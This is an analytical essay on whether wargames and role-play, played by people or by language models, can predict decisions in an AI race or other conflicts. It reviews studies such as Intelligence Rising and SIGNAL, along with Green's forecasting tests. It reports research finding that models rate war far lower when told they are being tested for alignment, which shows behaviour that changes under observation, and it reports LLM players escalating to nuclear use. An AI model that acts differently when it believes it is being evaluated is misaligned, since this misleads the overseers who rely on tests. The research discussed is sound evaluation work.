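A model like this can explain that Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps and still get its own position wrong. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the result of the arithmetic raised its accuracy on the test from 52% to 76%. In a separate trial, Unsafe choices were more common with a card showing the immediate consequences of each move than without one (61% versus 52%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

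The researchers then replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through eight different stories. When P meant Safe, six of the stories changed how Qwen2.5-7B played compared with a plain, abstract version, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter shouldn't matter to a player who understands the game. Qwen2.5-7B also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time, so the result shows confusion more than strategy.

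The audit and the renaming results apply only to Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk so consistently that it could probably keep track of the race, though nobody has published the same audit for it.

Larger models are sensitive to wording too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. Every model's score went down, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 27 to almost zero.

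The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of winning was the biggest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths were the biggest influence on 12. Mentioning safety in the instructions for a race simulation could easily have a similar effect, and the designer might mistake the result for a finding about companies.

### The same exercise with people and with models

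Direct comparisons between language models and people began in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' responses were broadly similar but differed in individual actions and strategy, and the simulated players' discussions had what the paper calls "a farcical harmony".

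In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as business students in four crisis exercises, including one about Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

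The students may not be a reliable standard either. Only one group played each country, and a second group might have disagreed with the first almost as often. Running each exercise with two groups of students would show how much agreement to expect.

Models do better at predicting which way a change will shift people's choices. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used language models to recreate three foreign-policy experiments on people that other researchers had published in 2022. In one, participants chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. Reading about lives lost made both people and simulated players take more risks, whether they decided alone, as a group of equals or as a leader with advisers. Across the three experiments, simulated groups moved in the same direction as human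 groups in five of six comparisons.

Coin flips would match at least five of six about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The epidemic problem is also one of the most famous in psychology, and the model, GPT-4o, was very likely trained on text about it. An AI race treaty with a new kind of inspection would be a harder test.

The simulation did not predict which people would respond most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a personal trait and an experimental change. The human data showed a clear relationship in six of them and the simulated data in eleven, with no overlap. Adding simulated answers to a human sample that overrepresented some groups also made the estimate worse on average. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run with people.

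### A calm Russia and a nuclear war

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an older version of ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The scenario began with a Russian drilling platform anchoring in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

ChatGPT kept up the pressure for all five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

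Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the game. They and the attachés found ChatGPT's Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride, and its government worked without delays or corruption. It also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a shipping convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't allow one. No human team played Russia for comparison, and Wolfe accepts that it is inherently difficult to check whether such an adversary is accurate.

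Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the actions were concessions of various sizes, and no model ever chose one.

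The scoring rules probably explain a lot of this difference. In Payne's game, the side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. Conceding therefore loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much. Wolfe's institute instead penalized escalation, instructing ChatGPT to count NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home against it. Wolfe thinks this is one reason ChatGPT was so cautious.

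But the rules can't explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns. The two projects also used different models and scenarios. Researchers could test how much the scoring matters by giving one model the same crisis twice, awarding territory to the side that escalates more in one version and penalizing that side in the other. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame with AI players, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation and that researchers should find out.

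Deadlines also affected how well the models did. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike just before time ran out. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the results are a warning for anyone simulating an AI race, where it isn't obvious whether players should know which turn is the last. For this reason, players in the paid race aren't told when it will end.

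Richer simulations of the AI race itself are still prototypes. In an open-source example from 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model play their own developers. The test games lasted only three turns, and the models' strategies changed with the scoring formula. They stockpiled more chips when it rewarded resources and showed more restraint when it rewarded good behaviour, as judged by other models. There is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's managers to decide as Claude would, so having Claude play Anthropic doesn't necessarily make the game more realistic.

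### What model players are good for

Before paying any volunteers, a designer could have models play a new game thousands of times to find loopholes in its rules, which exist whether people or models find them. In the paid race, for example, a single Unsafe move beats a rival who always plays Safe. These trial runs could also show that one team in a role-play nearly always wins, or that some options are never worth choosing, as may be true of the concessions in Payne's game.

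Models can also suggest moves that the organisers overlooked. ChatGPT's safety zone had no legal basis, but it forced the attachés to debate how NATO should answer a false legal claim, which a real adversary might make too. The organisers can judge whether such a move is plausible, so it doesn't matter much whether the model resembles a Russian official.

It matters a great deal when the question is how often companies would cheat on a treaty, or whether a president would attack a rival's data centres. More runs can't answer such questions without human evidence to check them against. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. Pham's results support her, since the human players showed eleven patterns in a very simple game and were more varied than any of the models.

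Models also can't replace people in games meant to teach the players. An official who spends two hours in a RAND exercise may discover that her department has no plan. She would miss that experience if models played in her place and she only received a report.

Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One of his concerns is models that adjudicate as well as play, because the same kind of system then decides both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. Requiring such a safety case seems too strict for a game that only produces ideas for people to examine, but about right for one that produces probabilities.

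### When a model advises the real decision-maker

If officials ask a model for advice, its behaviour matters even if a human would behave differently. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. The danger in that case is that the model might recommend a more aggressive response than a human general would.

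Older results are useful as a warning, though not as a description of current models. All five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 3, 2026) presented a test of how current models answer questions about nuclear policy, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The company says it doesn't think AI should make nuclear decisions, but it wants to know how models behave before people use them to inform real ones.

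Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that may influence decisions and see how they fail. The tests need careful wording. In Chupilkin's experiment, a model looked much less willing to start a war when it was told it was being tested for alignment than when it was asked the same question without that warning.

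## Which results the rules, facilitators and players put there

In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence changed how language models rated a war. The rules of a tabletop exercise contain many more hints about what matters and what players are supposed to do. Such hints are fairly easy to look for in Intelligence Rising, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rule or game component that goes with most of the behaviours they report.

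### What the rules invite

| What keeps happening | What in the design invites it | What the players add |
|---|---|---|
| Teams hack each other and steal research | Cyber power is one of the four numbers that describe a team, and two kinds of hacking tool are on the technology tree | Little, since people tend to use whatever a game gives them, though they choose whom to hack |
| Teams deceive each other | Teams may keep any policy action or research project secret | Quite a lot. The rules let a team hide a project, but don't make it criticise others' ethics at the same time |
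| Someone breaks the treaty | The facilitator asks each party whether it will comply or defect | Unclear, because the question itself suggests cheating |
| Companies outpace governments | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments act early | Some. Governments could act early and usually don't |
| Global stability falls | New applications have harmful side effects, progress is deliberately fast, and each team has only two policy actions a turn | Little. Problems can easily pile up faster than teams deal with them |
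| American policy reverses | Dice decide a US election every second turn | Some. Players choose how far a new president departs from the old one's policies |
| The side that is behind attacks near the end | Most games stop once somebody deploys the most advanced AI, so an attacker rarely has to live with the results | A fair amount, since players could negotiate instead |
| Companies neglect safety until late | There are few turns, and safety research uses capacity that could go into speed | A lot. Safety research is available from the start |
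| The ending depends on luck | The facilitator usually rolls dice for safety, even when a treaty has held | Nothing, apart from improving the odds |
| China's government and company act as one | Nothing obvious. The facilitators introduce them as separate teams | Nearly everything |
| No team waits before deploying | Waiting may cost a team its victory, though the facilitator's offer of a delay should encourage caution | Most of it |

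One way to judge these results is to compare them with what random choices would produce. If the two governments and two companies each tossed a coin to decide whether to keep a treaty, 94% of treaties would have at least one defector. So finding a defector in most treaties doesn't show that players were especially treacherous.

Random choice, however, is very unlikely to explain why no team waited. If facilitators had offered a delay 30 times (the paper gives no exact number) and teams had tossed a coin each time, the chance that nobody waited would be about one in a billion.

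A pattern that isn't random can still come from the rules, if the rules reward it. Intelligence Rising gives each team its own "victory conditions", which probably leads players to see the game as a contest, even though the rules don't state that Washington's gain must be Beijing's loss. To test this, a designer could instead give every team the same score, based on how well people worldwide are living at the end. If teams still raced and refused to wait, the separate victory conditions would be a poor explanation.

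### Same rules, different teams

Comparing teams that play by the same rules gives better evidence about the players. The American government and its company could have sat at one table and planned everything together, as the Chinese pair did, but they bargained instead. Both pairs had the same turn structure, so it can't explain the difference.

The players' ideas about the two countries are a much more likely cause, though the facilitators may also contribute by making nationalisation harder for the American side. The merged Chinese team is therefore good evidence of what educated Westerners believe about Chinese companies, but weak evidence of how Tencent would behave.

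American company teams also sometimes refused to build autonomous weapons for their government. The technology tree offers these weapons, and the government was often willing to pay for them, so the game's design encourages teams to build them. The refusals probably came from the players, though a team might have hoped to gain soft power by refusing.

### Three people who designed, ran and described the game

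Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox helped design Intelligence Rising, decided what happened in it and wrote the study with Saeri. They note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that facilitators recruit new colleagues through their professional networks. Organizers of some wargames appoint separate adjudicators, called a white cell, when they need more objectivity or when players might distrust the person in charge. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator usually does this job.

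In the paper's list, 33 of the 43 games had only one of the three as a facilitator, so nobody else on the panel could correct that person's memory of those games. A facilitator's expectations can also turn into apparent findings. Someone who believes export bans provoke invasions may tell the players so, as Gruetzemacher did in Paris, and later remember that export bans tend to lead to invasions.

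The written forms help, but facilitators filled them in for only 17 of the 43 games, and those games were probably not a random sample. For example, if 18 of the 43 games ended in fighting, and facilitators completed the form after 60% of those games and 25% of the others, there would be about 17 forms, of which 11 described fighting. Anyone relying on the forms would conclude that 65% of games ended in fighting, when the true figure would be 42%.

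Facilitators use the form to rate themes including espionage, military threats, agreements and competition for talent. All four also appear among the study's twelve groups of recurring behaviours. They may just be common, but a facilitator who has rated espionage after every recorded game will probably remember it more easily than something that wasn't on the form.

The designers want the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and since 2024 it has belonged to a charity with a similar aim. A game that ended quietly would do this less well, so any bias probably makes the results more alarming. There was little financial reason to exaggerate, since facilitators received a fixed fee for paid games and nothing for roughly half of the 43 games.

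Not all of their conclusions are the ones they would be expected to prefer, as their growing acceptance of a Chinese victory shows.

### Players who already knew the story

Many players were already interested in AI risk, and the five conference games drew all their players from the effective altruism movement. This weakens the finding that someone championed safety in almost every game, since a room of ordinary executives might have had no such champion. It makes the finding that players raced anyway stronger and more worrying, because people who have never thought about AI accidents seem likely to cut at least as many corners as people who have spent years worrying about them.

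This argument assumes that the players were making decisions, but they may have been acting out a story they already knew. Someone who has read a lot about AI races knows how the chief executive in such a story behaves, and may think that playing the part well means racing. In that case, expertise would make racing more common in the game, but the racing would not be evidence of how real executives behave.

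There is some evidence that players' knowledge and backgrounds shape what comes up in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players became better informed over the years, and that this tends to focus games on the harder problems of racing and coordination. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business looked more at institutions and markets.

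However, players often objected to a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to control everyone else's future. The story is familiar to people who worry about AI, so players who were only repeating what they had read would presumably have accepted it.

Organisers could test this by asking players, before they learn the rules, to write down how they think a typical game will go. If players who expect a race end up racing much more than players who don't, expectations probably matter a lot. Running the same game with managers who have never read about AI risk would also help.

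### Why the Chinese team looks careful

According to the study, players portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as serious about safety. But most of the players were Europeans or North Americans who found Chinese roles harder to play. Many of them also cared about AI safety, and a player who doesn't know what the Chinese leadership would do may choose what she would do herself.

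The rules also favour China here, because the American team faces regular elections and the paper describes no comparable rule for the Chinese leadership. If the designers had included a Chinese succession crisis, players might have found China harder to rely on.

These two influences probably make China look safer. Others may have the opposite effect. For example, a Westerner playing China who imagines its government as ruthless may be quicker to invade Taiwan. Nobody knows the net effect, so the games can't show which country would be more careful with advanced AI.

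An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Half the groups would play the usual game, and half would play it with the countries renamed Green and Purple. If Purple, which has China's resources and political system, were no more careful than Green, players' ideas about China would be the likelier explanation. Recruiting Chinese players for some of the ordinary games would be harder but more informative.

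### What the designers claim

Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose nearly all of these biases. They also published a list of the games and their facilitators, and they ask other teams to create and run similar games so that everyone can compare the results. Intelligence Rising can work as a teaching game even if the facilitator exaggerates the odds of a war.

This defends the game well but the paper only partly, because the paper ends with recommendations for governments and companies. One is that governments explore nationalising AI companies early so that they don't have to do it suddenly and with little planning. That may be sensible, but the games can't show that it would work, particularly when facilitators decided how well nationalisation went.

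### The race at an animal-welfare meeting

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour exercise for which 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw in September 2025. They wanted to find out whether their campaigning methods would still work after AGI arrived. The organisers adapted the exercise from the AI Futures Project's game, which they had first run once without changes. They had also tried an earlier version of the animal scenario at another event.

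The story began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, donors and the media. Their attention soon shifted away from chickens as the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China made more chips of its own, and a pause on AI development quickly collapsed. By the last turn, China had begun to stockpile food and the world seemed close to war.

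Sentient Futures reports that every run ended with the United States and China escalating their conflict. The players had come to discuss animals and still ended up in an AI race, which is some evidence against the idea that only AI-risk enthusiasts play out such races. The organisers would have preferred less of this, and if they ran the game again, they would force players to spend more of their actions on animals.

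As a replication, though, the exercise changed the players and the subject much more than the design. The AI Futures Project advised the organisers, who announced after the second round that American companies had built AGI. The organisers also wanted to test the movement's strategies under rapid AI progress and geopolitical stress, so they built both into the story. The result makes it less likely that the race depends on one kind of player, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the race depends on the game.

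### Four kinds of policy game

Even an unbiased facilitator couldn't use one game to answer every question. In a 2020 doctoral thesis, the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels divided games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The examples in the last column are additions to her scheme.

| Type | What happens | What it can support | Example from AI races |
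|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Experts reveal how they think a problem works and how it may develop | A description of informed people's beliefs, including where they disagree | Intelligence Rising, when most players work on AI |
| Alternative conditions | Players face similar decisions under different conditions | A claim that a condition changes decisions, given enough games | The AI Futures Project's variants with a cautious government, though single games can only suggest an effect |
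| Innovation | Players look for options that nobody is considering | A list of new ideas for others to examine | A session devoted to inventing ways to inspect data centres |
| Evaluation | Organisers judge players' actions against a standard | A verdict on how well those players met the standard | A drill to see whether officials follow the plan for a stolen AI model |

A system exploration game can reasonably support the conclusion that players who work on AI expect a race, but showing that secrecy causes races requires games with alternative conditions. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an earlier War on the Rocks article by Bartels, gives similar advice to officials who commission games: broad questions tend to produce topics for later study, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

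Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations. In 2023 they introduced a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of the study. They could roughly compare those games with the ones in the study. If governments still reacted slowly when players had the policy tree, a lack of ideas would be a less convincing explanation for the slowness. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because AI was changing quickly and different groups played each version.

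### Changing one rule at a time

Tecott writes that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues suggest researchers can run wargames as controlled experiments, changing one feature at a time. For example, in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL, an online wargame about nuclear weapons, to test whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players led imaginary countries called Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds, competing for territory, resources and infrastructure. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons. In another 216, they also had less powerful ones and ones designed to disable electronics. The rules required no adjudicator, and the website recorded every move.

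Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games, whether or not they had the extra weapons. Since everyone knew which round was the last, Reddie and Goldblum also looked at the results without it. The figures fell to 61% in games with only large weapons and 66% in games with both kinds, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. In roughly one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in the final round, after which nobody could retaliate. Late attacks in Intelligence Rising may have a similar cause, because players can usually tell when the game is about to end.

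Reddie and Goldblum then put similar crises to 208 people in a survey. About a third of those with only large weapons recommended using one, compared with nearly two thirds of those who had both kinds. The extra weapons made a large difference in the survey but no clear difference in the game. Survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, so they could easily add a nuclear strike to their list. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

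A study's format can therefore change its results. Reddie and Goldblum don't know whether teams would have played differently from individuals, or whether more players, other ways of winning or a physical board would have affected the outcome. AI race games differ from one another in all these respects, so when two of them produce different results, it is hard to say why.

### What a test of an AI race would need

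To test whether secrecy encourages racing, organisers could toss a coin before each session to decide whether to use the usual rules or make every action public. The facilitators would come from outside the design team and wouldn't know what the designers expected to find. Each would run both versions, so that a facilitator who likes dramatic endings would affect both equally. Intelligence Rising already uses Google Slides and Discord, so organisers could record most moves with little extra work.

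The number of games is a bigger problem. Suppose companies race in 80% of ordinary games and 50% of games where actions are public. Researchers would need about 39 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Those 78 games would take about 360 hours, nearly twice what the three facilitators managed in four years. If public actions reduced racing only to 70%, researchers would need almost 600 games in total. Even SIGNAL's 425 games were too few to rule out that the extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by half or lowered them by a third.

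The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, is building an open archive of wargames and their data, and wants researchers to look for patterns across many games. Sharing records of AI race games this way would help, but the games would differ in so many rules that researchers would still struggle to identify the effect of any one rule. A shorter online game with fewer choices would be a more practical way to run hundreds of sessions.

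David Banks argues on his *wargaming research* page that judging wargames as experiments strips away most of what makes them distinctive, and that experimental standards can't explain why some of history's most prominent wargames produced meaningful results. His objection is a serious one for exercises about AI races, where the most useful moment in a session may be one that no designer anticipated. Removing free-form actions would make the results easier to count, but it might also remove the best ideas.

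The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* replies that strict rules can leave room for creativity, as they do in chess. SIGNAL partly supports this. Its players sought agreements not to use nuclear weapons first, asked for the protection of other countries' nuclear weapons, and made and broke alliances. But they could not nationalise a company or bribe an engineer, so researchers will probably need open games to find such moves and stricter games to study them.

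Players in SIGNAL also betrayed their allies, without a facilitator asking whether they wanted to defect, though competing for the highest score may have encouraged them. The defection check in Intelligence Rising would be easy to vary. The facilitator could ask each party whether it intended to defect in half the games that reached a treaty, and say nothing in the other half, where a team would have to think of cheating on its own and put its own research capacity into a secret project.

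## Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Even a game with neutral rules and varied players could fail to predict what real companies and governments will do. Researchers have tested role-play as a forecasting method by having people act out real conflicts and comparing their decisions with what happened. Role-play did well in these tests, but the conflicts were much simpler than an AI race.

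### Students against game theorists

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real disputes ended. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) kept five of those disputes and added three new ones.

One of the new cases was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which left Iraq short of water. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, both armies massed on the border, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments to a meeting.

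Green gave each student a role to read first, then a description of the dispute with the countries' names hidden. The students met in groups and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They then chose from a list the option that best matched their decision: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. In nine of the ten groups, Syria released more water, which is what really happened.

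Other people read the same material and picked from the same list without role-playing. Some were students using their own judgement. Others were game theorists. Green first emailed 558 of them, and 21 sent predictions. The table shows how often each method's predictions matched the real outcome.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
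| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to help sell its goods | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree about investing in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
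| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Game theorists were no more accurate than students using their judgement, and both groups barely beat guessing. More experienced game theorists did no better than the others. Role-play was right twice as often, though a single session was still wrong 38% of the time. Taking the most common decision across all the sessions of a conflict gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

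People often try to predict an opponent's decisions by imagining themselves in its place. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked 27 postgraduates at a naval school and 103 other students to do this for nine conflicts. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The benefit of role-play therefore seems to come from the parties responding to each other, which is hard to work through in one's head.

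### Objections to the tests

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. If role-play and game theorists were equally accurate at forecasting, role-play would do better in all eight only about 0.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that the method would work as well on other kinds of conflict.

The choice of conflicts is a bigger worry. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, warns that researchers who study past events may pick ones that would surprise experts, which makes expert judgement look bad. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play had about half the game theorists' error in both sets, so he saw no sign of bias. But this check would miss a bias that affected all eight conflicts. In three of them, students' judgement did clearly worse than guessing,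 which suggests that at least those three had surprising endings.

The multiple-choice format also makes forecasting easier. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list of options after the dispute was over, when they already knew which outcome to include. Even so, when Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, for three conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched what happened. Role-play still did best on these ratings, scoring 6.6 out of 10, while the game theorists scored 4.3 and random choices would have scored 4.1.

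There is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so Green tested what game theorists say after about 40 minutes with a problem. We can't infer from his results how well a carefully constructed model would have done.

The research also comes from a very small group of researchers. Armstrong and his collaborators had collected much of the data in Green's first study. He also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, then defended the study against those reviewers. He thought it unlikely that participants had simply done what the experimenters hoped, but suggested that someone who believes in game theory repeat the work. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, also asked for such a replication.

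The football dispute is only one case, but it best answers the worry about hindsight. Armstrong ran the role-play before the real negotiations, so nobody could have chosen the case for its outcome. Six of his ten sessions produced a strike, while only 4 of 15 judges expected one. He published his forecast in a newspaper in July 1982, well before the players walked out.

### What the Sigma games got right

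People often cite Sigma, a series of games about Vietnam that the Pentagon ran in the 1960s, as proof that wargames can predict the future. Senior officials and officers played on opposing teams, one representing the United States and the other North Vietnam and its allies. In the 1964 games, the American team gradually increased its bombing. The communist team kept fighting and shelled the airfields that the bombers flew from, and the players concluded that bombing would strengthen North Vietnam's will to resist. One game that year projected that the United States would have 500,000 troops in Vietnam and the communists would still win.

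The real war went much the same way. Communist forces shelled the air base at Bien Hoa in November 1964, and the United States began sustained bombing the following March. It eventually sent more than 500,000 troops and lost. Many writers later noticed the resemblance, including Kempster (1985) in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

Some of the games' celebrated predictions are weaker evidence than they look. The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing would start and when marines would land at Da Nang. In the game, American infantry arrived on 26 February 1965, and the real marines landed on 8 March. But the people playing the United States included officials who were planning the real war, so they were partly predicting their own decisions. Admirers also count as a success a game in which the enemy ambushed an American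 battalion near Tchepone, because South Vietnamese troops suffered heavy losses there in 1971. Each game had dozens of moves and the war lasted a decade, so some moves were bound to match real events.

People's memories can also make a game seem more predictive than it was. An ambassador recalled a 1963 game that ended in 1970 with half a million American troops in a stalemate and draft riots at home. But according to a 1966 Pentagon bulletin, the Sigma game planned for 1963 was about Indonesia and Malaysia, and the organisers cancelled it, so he was probably thinking of a different game.

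The forecast that bombing would fail is more impressive than the dates. War on the Rocks notes that the games repeatedly produced this result even when the scenario changed, and many of the players would surely have preferred a different one. But intelligence analysts had reached some similar conclusions without a game, so the games may have confirmed what some people in Washington already believed. A CIA history describes policymakers ignoring both the analysts and the wargames when the results didn't support their plans.

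### A nuclear war and a sunken fleet

In Proud Prophet, a secret game in June 1983, American officials tested actual US plans for a war with the Soviet Union. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part. According to Paul Bracken, a political scientist who also played, the American side used a few nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviets would back down. The Soviet side retaliated instead, and the simulated exchange grew until half a billion people were dead.

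The fact that no such war happened doesn't show that the game was wrong, because nobody tried those plans against the Soviet Union. Bracken believes that the game led American leaders to abandon some of their more dangerous ideas. He may be right, but this also makes it impossible to judge the game's accuracy, since people can take peace as proof that leaders listened, just as they would have taken a war as proof that the warning was correct.

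Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in the summer of 2002, is famous because the organisers overrode the result. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, commanded the opposing side, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked their fleet with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side went on to win.

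They had a practical reason, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in the rest of the exercise. But anyone who looked only at the final result would conclude that the American plan worked. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, took Baghdad in three weeks without losing a fleet, and then spent years fighting insurgents with cheap weapons. Van Riper's admirers can cite the insurgency, though his critics can answer that no fleet was lost. The exercise is better evidence that an attack on the fleet deserved study than that Iraq would carry one out.

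### Who needs to play

Green's students predicted the decisions of diplomats and football players fairly well, though they were neither. Armstrong cites a review of political role-plays that found similar results with experts and novices, and recommends casting people who resemble the real parties only if it is cheap. Expertise also didn't help people who made predictions without role-playing, according to Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003). Experts using their own judgement were right about a third of the time. They reached 45% when they worked systematically from similar past conflicts, still well below the accuracy of the students' role-plays.

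One reason role-play can predict real decisions may be that the role itself changes what people do. Armstrong had 83 groups play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, deciding what to do after scientists unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. No group withdrew the drug, and 76% of the groups kept selling it and fought the regulators, as Upjohn really did. When he asked 71 other people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose this.

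Acting as a group also seems to matter. In a later study by other researchers, 39% of people who voted alone as absent board members chose to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met did. If people who would never sell a dangerous drug themselves will sell one as directors, it is less surprising that players who worry about AI risk deployed risky systems in Intelligence Rising.

But the Panalba case has problems too. Armstrong invented some details to make the company's position look more extreme, and the board had no opponent to negotiate with. It was also the only conflict where Green's game theorists were more accurate than the role-players, by 84% to 76%.

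Experience made a clear difference in games about nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied the declassified records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972, many of them with senior officials. The players were very reluctant to launch nuclear attacks. They cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the weapons' usefulness in nine, and damage to their reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three.

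Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. He concludes that surveys of the public shouldn't stand in for the views of real decision-makers. The players of SIGNAL were also much readier than the officials to use nuclear weapons, but they were competing for points, so the game's rules may explain this difference as much as who was playing.

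Ludvik also disputes about a quarter of the decisions in Pauly's study on how to classify what players said. He notes that some scenarios may have given players no reason to consider nuclear weapons, in which case their holding back tells us very little. One game is more convincing because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, and the American players still couldn't see how using them would help.

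These findings are consistent if a student can learn what a striking nurse wants from a page of instructions, but can't learn an official's sense of what follows a nuclear strike that way. If so, the choice of players matters most for the rarest and most dangerous decisions. Attacking the data centres of a nuclear power is one of these, and few players in AI race games have advised a government on anything like it. They may therefore attack too readily, although the officials in Proud Prophet had that experience and their game still ended in a nuclear war.

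### Stakes, time and boredom

People in a role-play sometimes behave much as they would in the real situation, even though they know the stakes aren't real. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 65% of participants obeyed every order to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. When another researcher had people act out the experiment, knowing it was pretence, 80% obeyed fully. Psychology students who only predicted the result expected 1% to do so.

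A White House or a company boardroom is much harder to imitate than a laboratory. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American defence official who had played wargames, some of them designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". This is encouraging, but it is one man's impression, and he was comparing how the discussions felt rather than what was decided.

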